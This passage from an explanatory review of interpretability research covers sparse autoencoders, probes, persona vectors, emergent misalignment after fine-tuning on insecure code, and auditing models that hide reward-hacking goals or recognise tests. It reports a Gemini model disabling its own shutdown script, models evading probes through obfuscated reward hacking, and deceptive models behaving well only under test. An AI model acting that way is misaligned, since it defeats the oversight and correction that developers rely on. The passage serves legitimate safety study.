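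The two-neuron network that stored five concepts at 72-degree intervals shows what the penalty does. Suppose the autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions and λ is 0.1. Each explanation below reconstructs the activity perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty.

| Picture | Possible explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 × car front | 0.10 |
| Car | 1.62 × cat face + 1.62 × violin | 0.32 |
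| Car in the snow | 1.00 × car front + 1.00 × snow | 0.20 |
| Car in the snow | 0.62 × cat face | 0.06 |

The penalty favours the right answer for the car alone, but for the car in the snow it favours a cat, because the sum of "car front" and "snow" points in exactly the same direction as "cat face". Such coincidences should be much rarer in a model with thousands of neurons, but the example shows that a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the active entries are the concepts the model is using.

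Dictionary entries also come without names. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way of labelling them. A language model reads passages in which an entry was highly active, less active or inactive, and describes what activates it. It then estimates how active the entry will be in new passages. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

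Averaging these scores over a whole dictionary can mislead. A dictionary could get a high average because thousands of its entries each detect one pair of words, even if a few unreadable entries account for most of its activity. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each entry by how often it is active.

In October 2023 Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, including features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and could use some of the features to steer the model's text. The method was appealing because a complete set of features would include concepts that nobody had thought to probe for.

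### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues first trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations whose components they knew. They made each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activity but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of entries to be active at once, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, the fourth type found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common directions. The test is hard because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 of a small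 language model. Still, missing the rare directions is a bad sign for safety work, where the concept that matters may rarely appear.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and kept part of each one random. In one control, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use them. In another, the encoder weights E stayed random and the autoencoder learned the directions. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from where they started. The paper's main results compare these controls with fully trained autoencoders.

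| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activity accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these measures showed whether an autoencoder had found the model's own concepts, the fully trained autoencoders should have done much better than the controls. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the measures aren't good enough, which is a weaker claim than that the autoencoders learned nothing. The third control also still allows a lot of learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two unrelated directions in this model.

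They also cite evidence that a dictionary depends heavily on the random values its training starts from. Two autoencoders trained on the same model can therefore have different entries. Each dictionary may list some of the model's concepts, but neither can be complete.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues had worked on improving sparse autoencoders. In 2025 they tested whether the method helped detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, a task that people care about in its own right.

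The training set for the probes had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmless ones were disguised to look harmful, for example by including a dangerous-sounding passage but asking only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

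The team expected the autoencoder to do better on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on the raw activity can use every number in it, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few readable entries from the autoencoder seemed more likely to use the real concept.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better. Its AUC was 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data, and those that used about 20 entries could but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

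This is partly because the dictionary lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activity x, performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. A linear probe can add up small contributions from many directions, so it works whether or not the model represents harm as a single concept. In this case, a human-level concept with a few thousand labelled examples was more useful than a dictionary of concepts that nobody had chosen.

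The autoencoder's one clear success was exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the data, one of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution.

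Even finding accidental patterns may not require an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found them about as well with simpler methods. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results". The gains disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

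### AxBench

Researchers also hoped to use dictionary entries to control what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and several ways of finding a direction from labelled texts. Christopher Potts was part of the group, so the comparison came from within the field.

They took 500 concepts for each task from the labels of existing dictionaries for two Gemma models. A language model wrote example texts for each concept, and 144 labelled examples cost less than a cent. The simplest method computes

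direction = average activity on texts with the concept − average activity on texts without it

The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a model had to follow ordinary instructions while including the concept in its answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The combined score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero.

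Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in averages was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains a single direction on labelled examples to both steer and detect, and it came close to the best results on each task. Directions inside a network can therefore be useful for control, but good ones were hard to find without labels.

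Bad labels might explain some of this. The benchmark used names that language models had given to dictionary entries, and an entry called "baseball" may do something else when a researcher increases its activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their own posts. They looked for entries that were active on most posts with a certain tag and on few others, dropped those with little effect on the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each one they kept. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

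This is a fair correction to AxBench, but it gives up much of what made the method attractive. The relabelling needs human tags, and anyone with tagged examples can compute a difference in averages without training an autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept at most the 50 best matches from each set, but a user may want a concept that has no good match. They object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a user who just wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more for safety, where the concern is that a model might not follow instructions.

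### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

These results helped change the direction of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field had been most excited about understanding networks almost completely. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first tried to make them reconstruct network activity more accurately. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, because he couldn't tell from a lower reconstruction error what anyone could do with the dictionary.

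The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as keeping models from recognising tests, and picks an objective proxy task that researchers can try on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They also leave time to follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful.

The team tries simple methods first. In one investigation, a Gemini model solving maths problems sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down. Black-box methods were enough to explain this behaviour. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

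Sparse autoencoders do worse than linear probes and steering directions when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer, but Nanda still calls them "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody expected. Smith and colleagues likewise expect them to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures, but think the field has probably overinvested in them. Other groups are still developing the method. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a "turn-averaged" version.

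Some safety researchers object that nobody can plan important discoveries this way. Newton could hardly have listed the uses of his mechanics before working it out, and a check after two weeks might well have ended the project. In a more modest example, the discovery of induction heads later helped in the design of H3. Nanda's team accepts that curiosity sometimes leads to useful discoveries. But it thinks researchers already do plenty of such work because they enjoy it, so one more researcher would do more good on a practical project, though it admits that the present balance is hard to measure.

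Other critics fear that a focus on proxy tasks will displace work aimed at understanding. Researchers who work with a network's internals have to outperform prompting, which doesn't take the same extra effort. After a few years, the remaining projects would be the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone had learned why.

However, a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. If a researcher thinks a certain pattern of activity represents a planned rhyme, changing the pattern should change the rhyme. The team that worked on harmful requests also learned that dictionaries' reconstructions drop information needed on unfamiliar prompts. The critics' concern is more serious when a method does well but nobody can explain how it reached its answers, which fairly describes Anthropic's newest tool.

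### Translating activity into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. (Kantamneni had also led the 2025 study of autoencoder probes.) They use two more copies of the language model. One, the verbaliser V, receives the activity h from a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only that text and tries to recover the activity. Training reduces

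error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The idea is that if R can recover the activity from a text, the text must contain much of the activity's information. But the formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and early runs that began with plain copies of the model produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a passage. The texts then accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activity, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

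The explanations have led to at least one good discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

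Sparse autoencoders helped to confirm another case, in which a tool was deliberately set to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of dictionary entries found one for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was still reading the question.

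Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a more formal comparison, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about 52 such errors from documents about a fictional Oxford study, and was then trained to act on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, while hiding the reason. Another AI system acted as the auditor and had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Auditors with the new tool succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Those without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

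Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected all the odd behaviours. The team had trained both the autoencoders and the verbaliser on general text that didn't include the fictional study, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. The researchers also placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found the relevant concept. When they trained the verbaliser at a later layer, its output mentioned individual behaviours but not the common cause. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

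The simpler method of searching the training data worked well when the right data was available. Auditors who could search only the early training documents often typed in "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The sparse autoencoder added nothing in that setting. It is most useful when an auditor can't get the training data or doesn't know what to search for.

### Curved representations

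Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their tool may also be able to read information that a model stores nonlinearly, which sparse autoencoders and linear probes may miss. A dictionary of straight directions can also find such information and break it into pieces. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight opposite noon. If only one dictionary entry may be active, and the point is at an angle δ from the nearest entry, the best reconstruction leaves an error of

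sin²(δ)

With four evenly spaced entries, the worst angle is 45 degrees and the error is half of the total. With twelve entries, the worst angle is 15 degrees and the error is about 7%. Training a larger dictionary therefore improves the reconstruction by splitting the circle into more pieces. Someone who reads the twelve labels, such as "around midnight" and "around two in the morning", might not realise that they all belong to one continuous quantity.

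If two entries can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every time of day exactly. But three in the morning then has no entry of its own and is an equal mixture of "midnight" and "six in the morning". A verbaliser could write "about three in the morning", but it wouldn't reveal the circle, and the researchers accept that their tool can't describe the geometry of a representation.

### Explanations that contain inventions

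Because the verbaliser can write anything, it can also make things up. One explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a source that the passage didn't mention. General claims about the theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

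An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but claims about what a model suspects or intends are harder to check and matter most for safety. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might recognise a situation from the activity and guess what a model would think in it. The reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because a plausible guess may help recover the activity. The summaries used at the start of training may encourage such guessing, since Claude wrote them by guessing in this way.

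To check whether the two copies shared a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also edited explanations and used the resulting change in activity to steer the model. Replacing the rabbit with a mouse in an explanation of the couplet changed the rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that the text had captured something the model used, although some of the new endings made little sense.

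Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar approach to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. They counted a case if any one of 50 sampled tokens yielded an explanation that mentioned a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of real conversations. When the team rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one. The measure therefore seems to change in the expected direction, but the researchers warn against reading 26% as the true rate, because sampling more tokens would probably raise it.

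Compute also limits the tool. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens of new text, so the researchers find it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A linear probe needs far less compute. An auditor could therefore read explanations of a few suspicious passages to learn which concept to look for, then collect labelled examples of it and train a probe to check the rest of the text.

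## Emergent misalignment and its two explanations

The faulty training examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English questions in Russian looked much like the fault they caused, but the connection between training examples and behavior isn't always so easy to see. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some researchers explain this by what the training examples imply, and others by what changes inside the model. Both explanations have led to methods for predicting or preventing the problem, so we can compare how useful they are in practice.

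### Malicious answers after training on insecure code

Betley's training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, and neither made the models malicious. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner.

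Other groups soon found the same effect with other data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They call an answer misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. They tested the models on 44 of Betley's prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

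In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight of Betley's open-ended questions 30 times each. A language model graded 17–35% of the answers as misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

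In most of these experiments, a language model was told to write the bad answers, so the trained models might simply have picked up that model's tone. Reinforcement learning makes this explanation less likely, because the model being trained writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to other characters, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona.

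### What the training examples imply

The educational control is the best evidence that the insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. Giordani points out that the answers in the two datasets are identical and only the user's request differs. A programmer who provides insecure code without a warning is careless or malicious, while one who gives the same code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. A model that learns to predict such answers may also learn something about the kind of person who would write them.

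Giordani also calculated how each example would change some of the model's weights. Examples from the two datasets often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions. This finding is less striking because he first subtracted an average from the results. If he averaged over both datasets and they were the same size, the subtraction guarantees that the average changes for the two datasets point in opposite directions, however small the original difference was. The result shows that the model responds to the user's stated purpose, but not that educational examples would reverse the damage.

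Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the idea to reduce emergent misalignment. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction when they tested the model. This almost eliminated the misalignment that GPT-4.1 otherwise learned from three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheated on a task, and expressions of unpopular tastes that few people would call harmful, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

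The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the bad answers less surprising. During training, the correction to the score of the right next token is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a token in a flawed answer has a probability of 0.1. The correction is then 0.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the correction falls to 0.1, and the model has much less reason to change its general behaviour.

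Inoculation didn't remove the misalignment completely. Some other instructions brought it back, including one about the security of the model's code that didn't mention malice. Tan and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on the educational dataset. Both kinds of model may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts.

The dataset of unpopular tastes suggests that a developer can't prevent the problem just by removing harmful text. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

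They link this to what the model "believes", which they measured before training by giving it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to each option. The more strongly a model favoured the right answer over the kind of wrong answer in its training data, the more misaligned it later became. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in each subject, although each figure covers only five levels of wrongness. This explanation involves both the data and the model, since training on the same wrong answer could be harmless for a model that didn't already favour the right one.

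In contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues began with a puzzle about concepts. People describe the training task as "writing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and neither description explains how one leads to the other. To look for a better description, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries, which they had trained on GPT-4o's middle layer:

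1. They ran the model on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and recorded how active each entry was.
2. They ranked the entries by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each entry's direction to the original model's activity, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the passages that most strongly activated these ten.

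The most powerful entry was active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models. Several other entries concerned sarcasm.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. When the model is later trained to predict bad advice, training can reduce its error by making the features of a character who gives bad advice more active. Such characters also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes in other contexts too.

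Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single jailbreak feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. The researchers had chosen about 30 candidate features per model, partly by reading their labels. As a control, they tested 50 features in each of three models, chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment.

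The labels therefore helped, but only about a fifth of the chosen features had the expected effect. How much a feature's activity had changed during fine-tuning also didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment didn't always reverse it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, this failed to repair models across all three subjects, although other features reduced misalignment to about 1%.

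Giordani proposes a simpler account, in which fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training and the model returns to how it behaved before. In his tests, the misaligned version of Qwen assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer as the version without safety training. Wang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and had never been trained to refuse harmful ones, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

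The sparse autoencoder did better here than in the tests with harmful requests, where the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. Wang and colleagues didn't know which concept to look for, and they say the autoencoder gave them useful hypotheses faster than simpler ways of finding directions.

### Early warning and repair

Wang and colleagues also tested how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. With 6,000 examples in each training set, visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the ordinary test still found no misalignment. A model trained to cheat on programming problems also scored zero on that test, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

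These are advantages over a test based only on the model's answers. However, the team chose the feature because it caused a kind of misalignment they already knew about. They acknowledge that the case was also easy because the fine-tuning was brief and the bad behaviour was obvious. The feature also provides a warning only after someone has trained the model.

The most effective repair was further training, which didn't use the feature. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's score to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The persona account helps explain why so little data from an unrelated subject was enough, since the examples may only have had to make one character less active.

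This repair may also be less complete than it appears from the scores. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2026 paper, *Conditional Misalignment*, in which Jan Dubiński and colleagues tested later training on good data, inoculation prompting, and diluting the bad data. After any of the three, a model could pass general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who fixes a model this way should therefore repeat the test with prompts about code.

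### Computing a persona vector

Persona features came from a dictionary that the researchers had to interpret afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic started from a trait that people can name, such as evil or dishonesty, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an application of the method to a small Llama model:

1. A language model writes five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
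2. The model under study answers a set of questions under each instruction, which gives 400 answers in all.
3. A rating from 0 to 100 shows how strongly each answer expresses the trait. The researchers keep answers above 50 that came from encouraging instructions and answers below 50 that came from discouraging ones.
4. They average the model's activity over the remaining answers in each group and subtract one average from the other.

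The result is a direction v, computed with the same difference in averages that performed well at detecting concepts in AxBench. The rating step is necessary because a model may not follow its instruction, and a polite answer in the "evil" group would make the difference between the groups less clear. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits.

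The method needs a model that can write fluently, which limits how early in training researchers can trace a trait. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a trait's direction may exist before the method can detect it.

To use the vector, researchers measure how far some activity h extends in its direction:

projection = h · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a model has only two units. Its average activity is (3, 1) on evil answers and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so the persona vector v is (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves the model's activity on neutral questions from (1.2, 0.8) to (1.9, 2.0), the projection onto v rises from 1.2 to 1.9, a shift of 0.7 towards evil. The second unit changed more, but this doesn't affect the projection, because a persona vector measures only the trait that someone chose.

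Anthropic's team found that such shifts correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. They also proposed that developers screen data before training by running the training answers through the original model and flagging a dataset as suspicious if it has a high projection onto "evil" or "dishonest". In principle, this could catch data that looks innocent to a person.

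### Predicting misalignment before training

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this check alongside filters that read only the text. They chose 12 recent facts and generated two sets of training answers for a false version of each. For the first set, they instructed a model to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to the model a world in which the falsehood was true, and its consequences. They deleted the instructions and trained on the questions and answers alone. The second set produced less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 facts.

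Llama Guard, a program that classifies unsafe text, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, when asked to rate harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76–99% of each dataset of openly harmful medical or financial advice. The persona vectors did better, since both false datasets scored higher than matched true ones on dishonesty, manipulativeness and especially hallucination. But the two false versions scored similarly, so the vectors detected the falsehood but not which version would do more damage.

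A different internal measurement did track misalignment. After training, a truth probe measured how strongly each model still represented the original fact as true. Among the models trained on the first set of answers, this correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one exception, a fact about Pluto. A developer can't take that measurement before training, and the model's earlier belief in the fact wouldn't help because it is the same for both versions. An obvious experiment is to put the deleted instruction back into the training data, which would amount to inoculation, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave this to future work.

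Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, show that a forecaster can do fairly well without reading any internal activity. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour became significantly more common in multiple-choice tests. Their forecaster combines four numbers by logistic regression:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
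- how deliberately the new dataset seems to push towards it, according to a language model that reads samples
- the highest such rating the dataset receives for any kind of misbehaviour
- how often the target model chooses the bad answer before training

They tested it on the five most capable models, with datasets the forecaster had not seen.

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Target model's earlier answers alone | 0.410 |
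| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model asked directly | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned to make forecasts | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.801 |

The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, but the regression's probabilities were much more accurate. The regression relied mostly on the third number, which measures a dataset's strongest push towards any misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues included that number partly because research on personas inside GPT-4o suggested that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour through a general character. The regression itself uses no information from inside a model.

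They also used the forecasts to help a language model remove bad examples from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations. Filtering often reduced misalignment in the multiple-choice tests. In longer simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, a difference too small to be conclusive. So the forecasts are useful for deciding which datasets to examine, but it isn't clear that filtering with them makes a model behave better.

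No published study compares this forecaster with persona vectors on the same datasets. The pairs of false facts would be a good test, because both versions look harmless and one is reliably worse. Persona vectors have already failed to distinguish them, and a language model reading the text might fail too. The choice of method also depends on cost and access, as the forecaster works on models whose weights are secret, while persona vectors require access to the model's internal activations.

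### Removing text before pretraining

If misaligned personas come from characters in the original training text, developers could try removing those characters. To look for the source, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models and found the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many contained stories about villains, domination and agents who cause harm.

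Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on the same content did after a language model turned it into instructions and responses. The form of the text, or the way a language model phrases it, therefore seems to matter as well as the subject. This is a problem for any filter that looks only for villains, though removing them might still help. These experiments added villain stories to a finished model. Testing whether the personas still form without such stories would require training a new model that has never read any.

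Developers have a clearer reason to filter dangerous knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering pretraining data can give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to remove. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, and a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker can recover it. If the model never learned how to make a weapon, the attacker has to teach it. Tan and colleagues similarly contrast filtering with inoculation, after which unwanted knowledge or tendencies may still leak out.

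Filtering controls a model without anyone reading its internal activity, but it still depends on human-level concepts because someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. It is also much better suited to controlling what a model knows than to shaping its character. A developer can list the techniques a model shouldn't know, but no one would think to list wrong sums or unpopular tastes in music as text that makes a model malicious.

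### Training on a probe's signal

Orgad and colleagues write that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and choosing data, with little help from understanding the model. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, wants to change this. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes current practice as training an opaque system on chosen data and, when something goes wrong, retraining it on different data. Its example is the GPT-4o release that flattered users. Expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt "off", but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause.

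Goodfire's alternative is "intentional design", which means using knowledge of a model's internal activity to control what it learns during training. The company's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath described a first trial in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). They trained a probe to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. While the model is writing, the probe can trigger the insertion of a few words that prompt the model to check itself. During further reinforcement learning, the probe's output forms part of the reward. The company reports that this reduced hallucinations.

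Many safety researchers object to the second use. Training rewards whatever lowers the probe's reading, and a model can lower it either by telling the truth or by representing falsehoods in a way the probe no longer detects. The latter is worse than having no probe, because the model still says false things and the developer can no longer use the probe to catch them. The interviewer cites OpenAI's work on "obfuscated reward hacking", in which models learned to evade a monitor.

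Balsam and McGrath reply that the details of the method matter. They run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that in simplified form the reward for an answer y includes the penalty

−λ × P(F(y))

where F(y) is the frozen copy's activity on the answer, P is the probe's estimate that the answer contains a hallucination, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training changes the model that writes the answer but not the copy that reads it. The writer therefore gains nothing by rearranging its own internal activity, and can earn a higher reward only by writing something different. McGrath's general principle is that developers shouldn't try to block what the training objective rewards, because a network with so many weights will find a way around the obstacle. They should change the objective so that the easiest thing to learn is also what they want.

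This addresses the worry about hidden representations well, but it doesn't rule out answers that fool the frozen copy. The adversary that beat KataGo also trained against a frozen network, and it won by finding positions that the network evaluated incorrectly. Similarly, a language model could learn to phrase falsehoods so that the copy treats them as true, or to be so vague that it states nothing false. Developers can check for both by having people verify a sample of answers and by counting how many true, specific statements the model still makes. They could also reserve a second probe for testing.

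Balsam and McGrath agree that the techniques are immature and say that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet, but they think the speed of AI progress justifies the research. Both also co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses probes and sparse autoencoders to predict what a model will learn from people's preferences between answers, and then to adjust the training signal. Chen and colleagues describe that paper as a complement to their own work.

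## Auditing models that recognise tests

After training, filtering or repairing a model, developers usually decide whether it is safe to release by testing how it behaves. Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model could pass general tests but misbehave on prompts resembling its original training data. The problem is broader for models that can recognise tests, since they may behave well only because they are being tested.

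### The argument for evidence from inside

Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), argues that testing alone can't rule out deception. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and his argument, with some steps filled in, runs roughly like this:

1. Developers choose the data, architecture and training method but not the mechanisms a network develops, so training could produce a deceptive model without anyone intending it.
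2. Two models can behave identically in every test and differently outside the tests.
3. A deceptive model has a reason to behave well during tests, so tests are least reliable for the behaviour that matters most.
4. Behaviour in tests therefore can't show which of the two models a developer has, and some of the evidence must come from inside.

Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers aren't worthless, but nobody should rely on them. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, and would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic within five to ten years.

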